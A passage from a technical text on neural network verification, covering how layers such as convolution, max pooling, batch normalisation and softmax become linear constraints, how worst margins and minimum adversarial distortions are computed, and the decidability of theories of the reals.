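An input region can be unbounded. Wurm's 2024 paper allows an infinite radius, which makes the region the whole input space. Linear programs can handle unbounded regions. If an output can grow without limit, the solver can return a direction in which it grows, and a point far enough along that direction exceeds any given upper limit.

Properties that hold on a bounded region often fail when the bounds are removed. In the running example, y never exceeds 1 on the unit square, but the input (2, 0) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and y = 3. Far enough along any straight line, a ReLU network stays on one linear piece, so each output either becomes constant or grows or falls without limit. Robustness with an infinite radius would require the classifier to give every input the same label.

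Some encodings also need finite limits. Tjeng and colleagues represent an undecided ReLU using a lower and an upper bound on the value it receives, and these bounds may not be finite if the input region is unbounded. The ACAS Xu property φ1, as given in the earlier table, has no upper limit on the distance or on the aircraft's own speed. Adding the limits given for φ7 makes φ1's region a box.

### What a region should represent

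Critics often object that norm balls contain the wrong inputs. If a white digit on a black background moves by one pixel, some pixels along its edge change from 0 to 1. An L∞ ball around the original image must have radius at least 1 to include the shifted one, and a ball that large includes every image. Even at radius 0.5, the ball around any image contains the grey image in which every pixel is 0.5, so no classifier can be robust at that radius around both a 3 and a 7. Smaller balls avoid this conflict, but they exclude most shifts and rotations and include a lot of faint noise that no camera would produce.

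Experience with particular methods supports the objection. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a literature review, notes that one method's limit on tolerable perturbations does not apply after an affine transformation of the input. Tjeng and colleagues agreed that defining a set of images that look similar to the original was still an important research problem.

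One argument for norm balls is that they have an exact definition, while the ideal region, like the concept of a cat, may be impossible to write down mathematically. A ball can also contain a more realistic region. For example, UNSAT on the L∞ ball of radius 0.1 proves robustness to every brightness change of up to 0.1. Robustness to brightness changes does not prove robustness on the whole ball, and a counterexample from the ball may be irrelevant to a user who cares only about brightness.

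Unnatural images also matter when defending against attackers, who have no reason to limit themselves to images that a camera would produce. The ball is a common standard for comparing such defences. For one MNIST classifier and a radius of 0.1, an attack had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test images, while earlier proofs had shown only that the true figure was at most 5.82%. Tjeng and colleagues established that it was exactly 4.38%. This figure measures how sensitive the classifier is near those test images, but it is of little use for predicting errors on new photographs.

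The objection is much weaker for controllers with a few physical inputs, because the region can be the entire operating range. The ACAS Xu property φ7 covers every angle and a wide range of distances and speeds, so nobody has to choose typical encounters and draw balls around them. But large regions are harder to verify, and Reluplex timed out on φ7.

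## Turning layers into linear constraints

A network for images or text usually contains more than affine maps and ReLUs. It may also pool, normalise or clip values, or add one layer's output to another's. An exact solver requires every layer of such a network to be written as linear equations and inequalities, with either-or choices where needed.

### What makes a translation exact

For a set of constraints on x and y to translate a network N, Bollig requires that x and y satisfy the constraints if and only if N(x) = y.

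Each half of this condition rules out a different error. If the constraints allow an output that the network does not produce, the solver may return SAT with a false counterexample, which can be caught by running the network on that input. If they exclude an output that the network does produce, the solver may miss a real counterexample and return UNSAT, which gives no input to check.

The translation of a whole network joins the constraints of its layers with "and", and uses the same variables for one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs. Bollig proves by induction that this translation is exact for ReLU networks and that its length grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The same argument works for other kinds of layer, so each kind can be translated separately.

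### Affine layers

A convolution slides a short list of weights, the kernel, along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. In an example from Albarghouthi, a kernel of length 2 runs over a sentence of four words, each represented by a number, and covers words 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4. If the kernel has weights w1 and w2 and bias b, the constraints are:

```
z1 = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b
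z2 = w1·x2 + w2·x3 + b
z3 = w1·x3 + w2·x4 + b
```

This is an ordinary affine layer with three outputs, four inputs and the matrix

```
w1  w2  0   0
0   w1  w2  0
0   0   w1  w2
```

Training has to keep the repeated weights equal, but a verifier can treat them as unrelated constants. The zeros matter more in practice. A 3×3 kernel on a 28×28 image gives 676 outputs, so the full matrix has 529,984 entries, but only 6,084 of them can be nonzero. Ladner and colleagues describe several tools, including nnenum, whose developers reduced its memory use in 2026 by improving how it handles such sparse layers.

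Average pooling replaces each block of values with its mean. For a 2×2 block the constraint is y = 0.25a + 0.25b + 0.25c + 0.25d, which is a convolution with four equal weights.

A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. If the block computes F(x), the constraint is y = F(x) + x, an addition of variables that the query already contains. The connection fits less easily into a network defined as a single chain, where x has to pass through the block's ReLU layers unchanged. One solution is the identity

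x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

which Bollig uses to replace neurons that have no activation function. It costs two ReLUs per value in every layer of the block, and the solver may have to choose their phases if x can have either sign. If x never falls below some number l, the always-active ReLU(x − l) + l from the earlier formula for maxima does the same job.

Batch normalisation rescales each value z to

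γ(z − μ)/√(v + ε) + β

where γ and β are trained numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and v are the mean and variance of z over the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. After training they are normally frozen, which makes the layer affine. For example, if γ = 3, v + ε = 4, μ = 2 and β = 1, the output is

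3(z − 2)/2 + 1 = 1.5z − 2

If the preceding affine layer computes z = w·x + b, substitution gives (1.5w)·x + (1.5b − 2), so the two layers become one with weights 1.5w and bias 1.5b − 2.

The square root is a whole number in this example but is usually irrational. If v + ε = 2, for instance, a program that stores weights as fractions can only approximate the combined weights. Its proof then applies to a network with slightly different weights, unless it accounts for the approximation error.

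Bunel and colleagues count batch normalisation and dropout among the operations that keep a network piecewise-linear at test time. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and normally does nothing at test time.

### Max pooling

Max pooling outputs the largest value in a block. For a 2×2 block with values a, b, c and d, the exact constraint is a choice between four cases:

- y = a, with a ≥ b, a ≥ c and a ≥ d
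- y = b, with b ≥ a, b ≥ c and b ≥ d
- y = c, with c ≥ a, c ≥ b and c ≥ d
- y = d, with d ≥ a, d ≥ b and d ≥ c

A tie satisfies more than one case, but those cases give the same y. For solvers that allow variables restricted to 0 and 1, Bunel and colleagues use one such variable per input to select the case, and exactly one of these variables must equal 1.

The other method uses ReLUs, through a shorter form of that earlier formula:

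max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

If a is larger, the ReLU adds the difference and the result is a. Otherwise it adds nothing and the result is b. For four values, apply the identity first to two pairs and then to the two winners:

```
m1 = b  + ReLU(a − b)
m2 = d  + ReLU(c − d)
y  = m2 + ReLU(m1 − m2)
```

If a = 0.3, b = 0.7, c = 0.5 and d = 0.2, then m1 = 0.7, m2 = 0.5 and y = 0.7.

The three ReLUs, arranged in two levels, have eight activation patterns, whereas the direct version has four cases. The extra patterns come from a comparison that does not affect the output. If a is the largest value, the second ReLU is still either active or inactive, depending on whether c or d is larger. For a 3×3 block, the direct version has nine cases, while the ReLU version has eight ReLUs and 256 patterns. A solver that fixes phases only when necessary can avoid most of this extra work, since it need not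 compare c with d once it has ruled out both as the maximum.

The two versions are equally exact but can give different approximations. Suppose a and b both lie between 0 and 1. Ehlers's solver, Planet, handles max pooling directly. According to Bunel and colleagues, its upper bound is the largest of the inputs' lower bounds plus the amount by which each input exceeds its own lower bound, which here gives y ≤ a + b. In the ReLU version, a − b lies between −1 and 1, so the triangle relaxation gives ReLU(a − b) ≤ (a − b + 1)/2, and hence y ≤ (a + b + 1)/2. At a = b = 0.1, where the true maximum is 0.1, the direct bound is 0.2 and the ReLU bound is 0.6. A solver using the looser bound may need to split more often to prove the same property.

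### Leaky ReLU, clipping, sign and rounding

A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number instead of replacing them with zero. With a factor of 0.01, the constraint is

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z ≤ 0 and h = 0.01z)

The same function is 0.01z + 0.99·ReLU(z), so a solver that supports only ReLUs can handle it with no extra choices.

Clipping keeps a value z between two limits l and u. Its output h has three linear pieces: h = l when z is below l, h = z when z is between the limits, and h = u when z is above u. Two ReLUs can express this as h = l + ReLU(z − l) − ReLU(z − u), which generalises the formula used earlier for pixel values. Two ReLUs have four activation patterns, but one of them never occurs here because z cannot be both below l and above u.

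The sign function outputs 1 or −1 and appears in binarised networks, which save memory by restricting weights, activations or both to these two values. If zero counts as positive, the constraint is

(z ≥ 0 and h = 1) or (z < 0 and h = −1)

The inequality in the second case must be strict. With z ≤ 0, the constraints would also allow h = −1 at z = 0, where the network outputs 1. Combinations of affine maps and ReLUs are continuous, so none can exactly reproduce the sign function, which jumps at zero, on a range that includes zero.

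A solver without strict inequalities can still handle some binarised layers. If all the weights and incoming values are 1 or −1, then z is a whole number, and z < 0 means the same as z ≤ −1. Batch normalisation before the sign function only moves the threshold. With the numbers used above, 1.5z − 2 ≥ 0 when z ≥ 4/3, which for whole numbers means z ≥ 2. The traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has three binarised networks. One has about a million parameters, all binary, while the other two also use batch normalisation with real-valued parameters.

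Rounding has one constant piece for each whole number, so over a bounded range it also has finitely many cases. Rounding matters for quantised networks, which replace floating-point arithmetic with integer arithmetic to run on small devices. A value rounded to an integer from 0 to 255 has 256 possible results, compared with only two phases for a ReLU, so verification by splitting into cases can become much harder.

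### Where piecewise linearity ends

Layer normalisation resembles batch normalisation but computes the mean and variance from the values in its current input. Subtracting the mean is still linear. Dividing by the standard deviation is not, because the divisor now depends on the unknowns. For a layer with just two values, a and b, let d = (a − b)/2. Before any final rescaling, the first output is

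d/√(d² + ε)

With ε = 1, this is about 0.71 at d = 1, 0.89 at d = 2 and 0.95 at d = 3. The curve keeps bending as it approaches 1, so no finite list of linear pieces describes it exactly.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies variables by each other. Suppose one number represents each word. The layer computes a query p·xi for word i and a key q·xj for word j, where p and q are trained weights, and multiplies them to get a score:

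p·q·xi·xj

The softmax function turns the scores for word i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted sum of other values computed from the words. These attention weights depend on the input, so the layer multiplies unknowns a second time, whereas constant weights would make the sum affine.

Softmax itself uses exponentials. For scores y1 to yn, it outputs

pi = e^yi / (e^y1 + … + e^yn)

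Like the sigmoid, it has no linear pieces. Whether an algorithm can decide every query about such functions depends on which logical theory their constraints belong to.

### Removing a final softmax

Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores yi into probabilities pi. The verifier can ignore this softmax when the query is only about which class has the highest score. All the probabilities share the same denominator and the exponential function always increases, so pi > pj exactly when yi > yj. The robustness queries for digits in earlier sections therefore have the same answers with or without a final softmax. The verifier can't ignore a softmax inside an attention layer, because later layers use its values and not just their order.

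Some thresholds on probabilities also become linear. With two classes, the condition "class 1 has probability at least 0.9" is

e^y1 ≥ 0.9(e^y1 + e^y2)

Moving the e^y1 terms to one side gives 0.1·e^y1 ≥ 0.9·e^y2, or e^(y1 − y2) ≥ 9. Taking logarithms gives

y1 − y2 ≥ ln 9 ≈ 2.1972

The same method works for a classifier with a single sigmoid output, where a probability of at least 0.9 means the sigmoid's input is at least ln 9.

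Because ln 9 is irrational, a solver that uses fractions needs a rational approximation. Proving y1 − y2 ≥ 2.1973 is enough to prove the property, and any input with y1 − y2 < 2.1972 is a counterexample. If the smallest difference falls between these bounds, the user can calculate ln 9 to more digits and rerun the solver with tighter bounds.

With three classes, the condition for class 1 becomes

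e^(y2 − y1) + e^(y3 − y1) ≤ 1/9

The boundary of this set is a curve, because a larger lead over class 2 can compensate for a smaller lead over class 3. Class 1 has a probability of about 0.859 when it leads both rivals by 2.5, and about 0.903 when it leads class 2 by 5 and class 3 by 2.3.

Linear conditions can still settle some of these queries. Class 1 has probability at least 0.9 if it leads both rivals by at least ln 18, about 2.89, because each exponential is then at most 1/18. It falls short if either lead is below ln 9. For a network whose smallest leads fall between the two values, linear conditions alone may not settle the query.

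### Rewriting and exporting a network

A verifier's answer applies to the network file it reads, which may compute a different function from the trained or deployed network. Most tools read ONNX files, and both the conversion to ONNX and the simplifications that tools make before solving can introduce differences.

Some rewrites are exact for every input. Taking the ReLU of four values and then their maximum gives the same result as taking the maximum first and applying one ReLU to it:

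max(ReLU(a), ReLU(b), ReLU(c), ReLU(d)) = ReLU(max(a, b, c, d))

If the maximum uses three ReLUs, this cuts the number of ReLUs from seven to four. Other rewrites need to be exact only on the input region. For example, the identity can replace a ReLU whose input cannot be negative there.

An exact rewrite can also make verification harder. Suppose z always lies between 1 and 3. Then ReLU(z) = z, and its phase is fixed. The expression 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) has the same value but contains two ReLUs whose phases vary. The Relusplitter benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include, deliberately uses this kind of effect by turning existing networks into equivalent ones in which more ReLUs have undetermined phases.

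Merging batch normalisation into the convolution that follows it can cause errors where the input is padded. Suppose the batch normalisation 1.5z − 2 comes before a convolution with the kernel (1, 1) that pads its input with a zero on the left. The first output is then 0 + (1.5z1 − 2) = 1.5z1 − 2. A program that merges the two layers by giving the convolution weights of 1.5 and a bias of −4, but leaves the padding at zero, computes 1.5z1 − 4, which is too low by 2. The outputs away from the edge are all correct, so a quick test might miss the mistake. Padding with 4/3 instead of zero would fix it, because 1.5 × 4/3 − 2 = 0.

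An exported batch normalisation layer must use its frozen mean and variance, not ones it computes from the current batch. The sign function can also cause errors, because ONNX's Sign operator outputs 0 for an input of 0, while a binarised network's sign function may output 1.

Comparing the original and exported networks on many inputs can reveal such differences but cannot rule them out. The competition does not check for them, because its organisers run counterexamples only on the exported file.

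Some networks are difficult to export. *Marabou 2.0* (2024), which describes the verifier that succeeded Reluplex, notes that PyTorch and similar platforms could not save quantised networks in the standard ONNX format. Researchers wrote the constraints by hand through Marabou's Python interface, using its Round and Clip operations. Others also wrote constraints by hand for Decima, a scheduler for computing clusters that uses a graph neural network, a type that is hard to express in ONNX. They checked whether a user could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved that this was impossible for most of the job profiles examined, but found that it could work for some. When constraints are written by hand, the exactness of the translation depends on the person who writes them.

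Benchmark designers sometimes change the network itself to suit the tools. Ladner and colleagues report several cases:

- **Vision transformers.** The designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation and used fewer layers than usual.
- **Learned database indexes.** The original system uses one network's prediction to choose which network to run next. Because tools did not support this switch well, the designers trained a single larger network instead.
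- **Drone control.** The designers trained a small ReLU network to approximate the drone's equations of motion, so that the query would contain no other nonlinear functions.

None of these changes is an exact translation. For example, a proof that the controller stabilises the approximated drone does not show that it stabilises a drone that follows the original equations without a bound on the approximation error.

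### What current verifiers handle

The 2026 competition's benchmarks include operators on both sides of the boundary. The table uses the overview by Ladner and colleagues and adds the number of linear cases for each operator.

| Operator | Linear cases | A benchmark that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1 | VGGNet16 (image classification) |
| Residual connection, batch normalisation | 1 | CIFAR-100 (image classification) |
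| Max pooling over k values | k | VGGNet16 |
| Leaky ReLU | 2 | Collins Aerospace |
| Clip | 3 | CCTSDB |
| Sign | 2, or 3 if zero has its own output | Traffic signs |
| Square | no finite number | Collins Aerospace |
| Sigmoid | no finite number | Distribution shift |
| Softmax | no finite number | Vision transformers |
| Sine and cosine | no finite number | ML4ACOPF (power grids) |

In ML4ACOPF, the network that predicts operating points for a power grid uses only affine maps and ReLUs. The sines and cosines come from the physical constraints in the property being verified. The specification format could not express trigonometric functions, so the designers built these constraints into a second part of the network.

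Tools differ in how many of these operators they accept. Bright, a 2026 entrant, supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs. In 2026, nnenum, which its developers describe as complete for ReLU networks, gained some support for residual connections. PyRAT also accepts sigmoid, softmax and the floor function, which rounds down. The winner, α,β-CROWN, handles max pooling, tanh, trigonometric functions and whole transformers.

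A tool that accepts an operator such as softmax or sine may not be able to decide every query about it. The tool can prove many properties with linear bounds, which it tightens by splitting the input range. But splitting never reduces the function to a finite list of exact linear cases, so the finiteness argument for ReLU networks does not guarantee that the search will end.

Early versions of Marabou supported only ReLU and maximum constraints, while version 2.0 supports more than ten kinds of nonlinear constraint. It splits piecewise-linear constraints into cases, which gives a complete method for networks with no other nonlinear constraints. For sigmoid and tanh, it repeatedly refines a linear approximation where the current candidate solution violates the true function.

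## Yes-or-no queries and optimisation problems

A verifier can use a network's constraints to answer the yes-or-no query of whether any input violates the property, or to find the input at which the property has the smallest margin. The second task is an optimisation problem, and its solution also answers the query.

### The sign of the worst margin

For an input x, the layers that Bunel and colleagues append to a network output the margin m(x), which is negative where the property fails. The worst margin over the input region X is

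m* = the smallest value of m(x) for any x in X

Suppose that X is closed (it includes its boundary), bounded and not empty, and that m is continuous, as it is for every ReLU network. A continuous function on such a set has a smallest value and takes it at some point x*. For the property m(x) ≥ 0, there are two cases:

- If m* < 0, then x* is a counterexample and the query is SAT.
- If m* ≥ 0, then every x in X has m(x) ≥ m* ≥ 0, so no counterexample exists and the query is UNSAT.

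For the strict property m(x) > 0, the same argument gives SAT if m* ≤ 0 and UNSAT if m* > 0.

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a maximum of 1 on the unit square. The property y ≤ 1.2 has the margin 1.2 − y, so m* = 0.2 and the answer is UNSAT. For y ≤ 0.9, m* = −0.1 and the answer is SAT.

A yes-or-no solver can also find m* to any chosen precision by answering several queries of the form "is m(x) < t for some x in X?". SAT means m* is below t, and UNSAT means m* is at least t. If t is the midpoint of an interval known to contain m*, each answer halves the interval.

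Isac and colleagues define reachability as the optimisation problem of computing the highest and lowest outputs over a set of inputs, perhaps with an error tolerance ε. In their yes-or-no version, the answer is yes if the highest output is at least 0, or at least −ε with the tolerance. As in the competition, a tolerance can change the answer. In the running example, "Can y reach 1.1?" is UNSAT without a tolerance but SAT with ε = 0.2.

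### Where the sign can mislead

Suppose the precondition in the running example were x1 < 1 instead of x1 ≤ 1, so the region is open along that edge. Then y gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. The property y < 1 holds, although its margin, 1 − y, has a greatest lower bound of 0 and no smallest value. A tool that added the missing edge would report a violation at x1 = 1, outside the region. Non-strict properties don't have this problem, because if the margin's greatest lower bound is negative, some input in the region has a negative margin.

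On an unbounded region, the worst margin may not exist. Without limits on x1 and x2, y can be arbitrarily large, so there is no worst violation of y ≤ 1.2, but the query is still SAT. For ReLU networks on a region described by ≤ constraints, this is the only way a worst margin can fail to exist, because each activation pattern gives a linear program that has no solution, is unbounded or attains its minimum. With curved activations, the margin can also approach a limit without reaching it. The sigmoid of x is positive for every real x but approaches 0 as x decreases, so "the output is above 0" holds with no smallest margin.

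A jump can cause the same problem even on a closed, bounded region. For example, the function (1 + sign(x))/2 − x, with sign(0) = 1, has no minimum on the interval [−1, 0.5]. For negative x it equals −x, which approaches 0 without reaching it, and for x ≥ 0 it is at least 0.5.

If the minimum is exactly zero, the answer depends on whether the inequality is strict. In the running example, y ≤ 1 and y < 1 both have m* = 0, but the first holds and the second fails. Bunel and colleagues (2020) removed the mismatch at zero described earlier by writing the property with > instead of ≥.

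### What each form gives

Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex and Ehlers's solver, Planet, are both special cases of branch and bound, a general method for finding a minimum. The method keeps an upper and a lower bound on m*. Running the network on any input in the region gives an upper bound, since m* cannot exceed the margin at that input. A relaxation, such as the triangle relaxation, gives a lower bound. If the bounds are too far apart, the method splits the problem, either on a ReLU's phase or by dividing the input region, and computes bounds for each part. It discards any part whose lower bound is above the best upper bound found so far, and stops when the two overall bounds are nearly equal.

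Sometimes the lower and upper bounds on the minimum meet without a split. In a small example from the 2020 paper, x1 and x2 lie between −2 and 2, the output is y = −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), and the property is y > −5. Both ReLUs receive values between −4 and 4, so the triangle relaxation limits their outputs to at most (x1 + x2 + 4)/2 and (−x1 − x2 + 4)/2. These limits add up to 4, which proves y ≥ −4. Running the network at (2, 2) gives y = −4, so the minimum is −4, exactly 1 above the threshold of −5.

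To get only a yes-or-no answer, the solver can start with an upper bound of zero. It then discards every part with a positive lower bound and stops at the first input with a negative margin. Three properties of the running example show how much computation this can save.

| Property | Worst margin | Enough for a yes-or-no answer | Enough to prove the worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 0.9 | −0.1 | one run, at (1, 0.5) | that run and three cases |
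| y ≤ 1.2 | 0.2 | three cases | the same three cases and one run |
| y ≤ 1.6 | 0.6 | the triangle relaxation, with no split | three cases and one run |

As before, the three cases are h1 inactive, both ReLUs active, and h1 active with h2 inactive. In each case y ≤ 1, and y equals 1 in the run at (1, 0.5).

An optimisation that stops early still leaves valid bounds. If a solver checking y ≤ 1.2 runs out of time after one run of the network at (1, 0.5) and one triangle relaxation, which gives y ≤ 1.5, it has still proved that the worst margin lies between −0.3 and 0.2. A yes-or-no run that stops there usually reports only a timeout. Tjeng and colleagues note that a solver computing the range of a hidden neuron can also stop at any time and use its best bound so far, contrary to what an earlier paper claimed.

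A margin is measured in the units of the network's output, so a larger margin doesn't by itself show that one network is safer than another. If we multiply the last layer's weights and the threshold by 10, the running example's margin increases from 0.2 to 2, but the same inputs still satisfy the property.

### Worst margin and minimum distortion

Two optimisation problems about robustness are easy to confuse. The first is to find the worst margin within a region of fixed radius around an input c. The second is to find the minimum adversarial distortion, which is the smallest radius at which a violation appears. This distortion is measured in the units of the input, such as pixel brightness, so rescaling the outputs does not affect it.

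The worst margin at a fixed radius and the largest safe radius can rank networks differently. Take the property y ≤ 0.6, the centre (0.5, 0.5) and L∞ balls, in which each input may change by at most r. At r = 0.25, the running example's largest output is 0.5, so its worst margin is 0.1. A second network, which computes 0.3 + 40·ReLU(x1 − 0.77), has a largest output of 0.3 at this radius and therefore a better worst margin of 0.3. But its output then rises steeply and passes 0.6 at a radius of 0.2775, while the running example stays within the limit up to a radius of 0.3.

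Tjeng and colleagues compute the minimum distortion directly, by minimising the distance from c over all valid inputs that the network misclassifies. Their formulation is a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU that receives z, with l ≤ z ≤ u and l < 0 < u, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·a
h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
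```

If a = 1, the second and fourth lines force h = z. If a = 0, the first and third force h = 0. For the L∞ distance, the solver minimises a further variable ε that must be at least xi − ci and at least ci − xi for every input i. For L1, it minimises a sum of such variables, one for each input, and for L2 the objective is quadratic. None of the three distances needs extra integer variables.

The minimum distortion also determines the answers to fixed-radius queries. Apart from ties, the share of test images with a minimum distortion above r is the network's robust accuracy at radius r. The minimum distortions therefore give robust accuracy at every radius, while running one fixed-radius query per image gives it at only one.

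### Finding the smallest radius by binary search

A yes-or-no verifier can also find the minimum distortion, because each ball around a given centre contains all the smaller ones. A counterexample at one radius is also a counterexample at any larger radius, and a proof that none exists at one radius also holds for all smaller radii. As the radius r grows, the answer therefore changes from UNSAT to SAT at most once. This would not be true if the region contained only the points at a distance of exactly r, since a counterexample at one distance does not guarantee one at a larger distance.

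In the running example, x1 = 0.5 + d1 and x2 = 0.5 + d2, with d1 and d2 between −r and r. Then h1 = ReLU(d1 + d2) and h2 = ReLU(d1 − d2). Depending on the phases, y is 2·d1, d1 + d2, d1 − d2 or 0. None of these exceeds 2r, and d1 = r gives y = 2r, so the largest output is 2r. The property y ≤ 0.6 therefore holds up to r = 0.3.

A binary search doesn't need this formula. It starts with a radius at which the property holds and one at which it fails. Here the property holds at r = 0, where the region is just the centre and y = 0, and fails at r = 0.5, where the point (1, 0.5) gives y = 1. Each call then tests the midpoint radius with the query y > 0.6.

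| Call | Radius | Largest y | Answer | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | UNSAT | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.75 | SAT | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 3 | 0.3125 | 0.625 | SAT | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 4 | 0.28125 | 0.5625 | UNSAT | 0.28125 to 0.3125 |

An initial interval of length L shrinks to length L/2^k after k calls, so reaching a precision of δ takes log2(L/δ) calls, rounded up. For example, narrowing an interval of length 0.5 to a precision of 0.001 takes nine calls.

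A SAT answer can shrink the interval further, because the counterexample may lie well inside the ball. In the second call, a solver might return (0.82, 0.5), where y = 0.64. That point is 0.32 from the centre, so the upper end drops to 0.32 instead of 0.375.

Enough calls can identify a minimum distortion of exactly 0.3, even though halving the interval from 0 to 0.5 never produces that number. For the L1 and L∞ distances, the minimum distortion is the optimum of a linear program and therefore, as explained earlier, a fraction of limited length. Two different fractions with denominators of at most D are at least 1/D² apart, so an interval shorter than 1/D² contains at most one such fraction. After six calls, the interval runs from 0.296875 to 0.3046875, and 3/10 is the only fraction in it with a denominator of 10 or less.

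The later calls tend to be the hardest, because they test radii close to the minimum distortion. A proof needs tight bounds just below that value, where the margin is small, and counterexamples are rare just above it. Tjeng and colleagues found that the PGD attack was far more likely to miss a violation when an image's minimum distortion was close to the radius being tested.

### Exact distortions on early networks

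The first such searches took a lot of computation even on tiny networks. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran a binary search with Reluplex on an MNIST classifier with three layers of 24 neurons and about 20,000 weights. They targeted all nine wrong digits for each of ten images. An attack supplied the first counterexample, and the search narrowed the distance to within 0.001. Since the attack's average L∞ distance was 0.063, a typical search needed about six calls to Reluplex.

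For L∞ distance, 38 of the 90 searches finished on the original network, and 81 finished on a second copy trained on attacked images to make it more robust. For L1 distance, only 6 finished on the original network and 64 on the copy. One reason was that the encoding used for L1 distance added a ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. The linear encoding of an L1 ball given earlier needs none.

The researchers wanted to know whether the second network was really more robust or only resisted known attacks. In the 35 cases where both L∞ searches finished, the average minimum distortion rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although the minimum distortion fell in seven of them. These cases may not be typical, since Reluplex could solve them. Over all 90 cases, using the smallest distance found whenever a search timed out, the averages were 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of about 3.3, but these averages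 include distances that had not been proved minimal.

Researchers can also use exact distortions to measure the error of faster methods. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compared Reluplex with an attack and with the paper's own method, Fast-Lin, which uses linear bounds to prove that no violation exists within some radius. The table shows averages for MNIST images with random target digits and L∞ distance, on two networks with 20 neurons in each hidden layer.

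| Network | Radius that Fast-Lin proved | Exact minimum distortion | Distance that the attack found | Fast-Lin time | Reluplex time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 3.25 ms | 38 s |
| Three-layer | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 6.12 ms | 11.6 hours |

Adding one layer of 20 neurons made Reluplex about 1,100 times slower. On both networks the attack came much closer to the exact value than the proof did.

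Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distortions for 100 images on each of the same two networks, and every run finished. They report that their mixed-integer method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex. However, their machine had eight processors, and they took Reluplex's times from Weng and colleagues, who had used a single processor thread.

Their fixed-radius queries handled much larger networks, including one with 107,496 ReLUs, where 0.31% of the images timed out. A small fixed radius helps because it determines the phases of many ReLUs. On an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a radius of 0.1, the verifier left the phases of only about 121 ReLUs undetermined on average and took 3.5 seconds per image. When it computed the ranges for all valid images and applied the radius only afterwards, the average time rose to 58 seconds. A solver that minimises the distance directly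 has no radius to start from, so running an attack first is useful for getting an upper limit on the distance.

### Approximating the minimum distortion

If r0 is the minimum distortion and a method proves robustness up to a radius r, the ratio r0/r measures how much the method gives away. In the running example, both ReLUs receive values between −2r and 2r, so the triangle relaxation gives

y ≤ (d1 + d2 + 2r)/2 + (d1 − d2 + 2r)/2 = d1 + 2r ≤ 3r

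This proves y ≤ 0.6 only up to r = 0.2. The true limit is 0.3, so the ratio is 1.5. For Fast-Lin, the averages in the table give ratios of about 2.5 and 3.

Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for every network with n neurons when the distance is L1. P = NP would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, and ln n is about 9.2 for a network with 10,000 neurons.

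Weng and colleagues start their proof from the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest number of sets from a given collection that together contain every item. Other researchers had already proved that this number is hard to approximate. The proof turns each instance into a network with one input per set, all starting at 0. With d sets, a set counts as chosen when its input rises above 1 − 1/d. The output becomes positive only when the chosen sets cover every item.

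For example, let the items be 1, 2 and 3, and let the sets be {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}. The smallest cover uses two sets, so two inputs must rise above 2/3, and the minimum L1 distortion is 4/3. In general, if the smallest cover uses t sets, the minimum distortion is t(1 − 1/d), which is close to t when d is large. A good approximation of the distortion would therefore give a good approximation of t.

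The exact constant in the theorem is less certain than its general form. In the proof, n is the number of items, but the network also needs neurons for the sets and for the maximum and minimum operations that combine them. The total number of ReLUs is still polynomial in n, so its logarithm is at most a constant times ln n. If n instead counts every ReLU, the barrier is therefore still logarithmic, but its constant may be smaller.

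The construction does not work for L∞ distance, because raising every input by the same amount gives no larger a distance than raising just one. The theorem also concerns the worst case over all networks, so a fast method could still do well on a particular trained network.

### Which form current verifiers use

The competition that Ladner and colleagues describe poses only yes-or-no queries. Its scoring takes no account of margins or of bounds from unfinished runs.

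The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, relies heavily on optimisation. It computes linear bounds on the network's output, tightens them by gradient ascent, and uses branch and bound if they are still too loose. Every intermediate bound is valid, so a yes-or-no run can stop as soon as the lower bound on the margin is positive. For smaller networks, the tool can also combine its bounds with a mixed-integer program.

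Researchers who compare training methods often run yes-or-no queries at a standard radius and count the answers. When some queries time out, the result is a range. On one MNIST network with 500 ReLUs and a radius of 0.1, Tjeng and colleagues stopped each run after 1,200 seconds. They found violations for 14.36% of the test images and left 16.45% undecided, so the true share of images with violations lay between 14.36% and 30.81%. Computing a minimum margin or distortion for each image would give more information, but the solver would have to keep working on images that a yes-or-no query could have settled sooner.

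## Which theories of the real numbers decide which networks

The finiteness argument for ReLU networks does not cover networks with sigmoids, softmax or layer normalisation, but another algorithm might still decide every query about them. If a logical language can describe what a network computes, and an algorithm can decide every statement in that language, the algorithm is a sound and complete verifier for that network.

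### Decidable theories

A sentence is a formula in which "for all" or "there exists" governs every variable, so it is either true or false. For example, "for all x and y, if x < y then there exists a z between them" is true of the real numbers. The theory of the real numbers in a given language is the set of all sentences in that language that are true of the real numbers. A theory is decidable if an algorithm can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given sentence of the language is true. The definition sets no limit on the number of steps.

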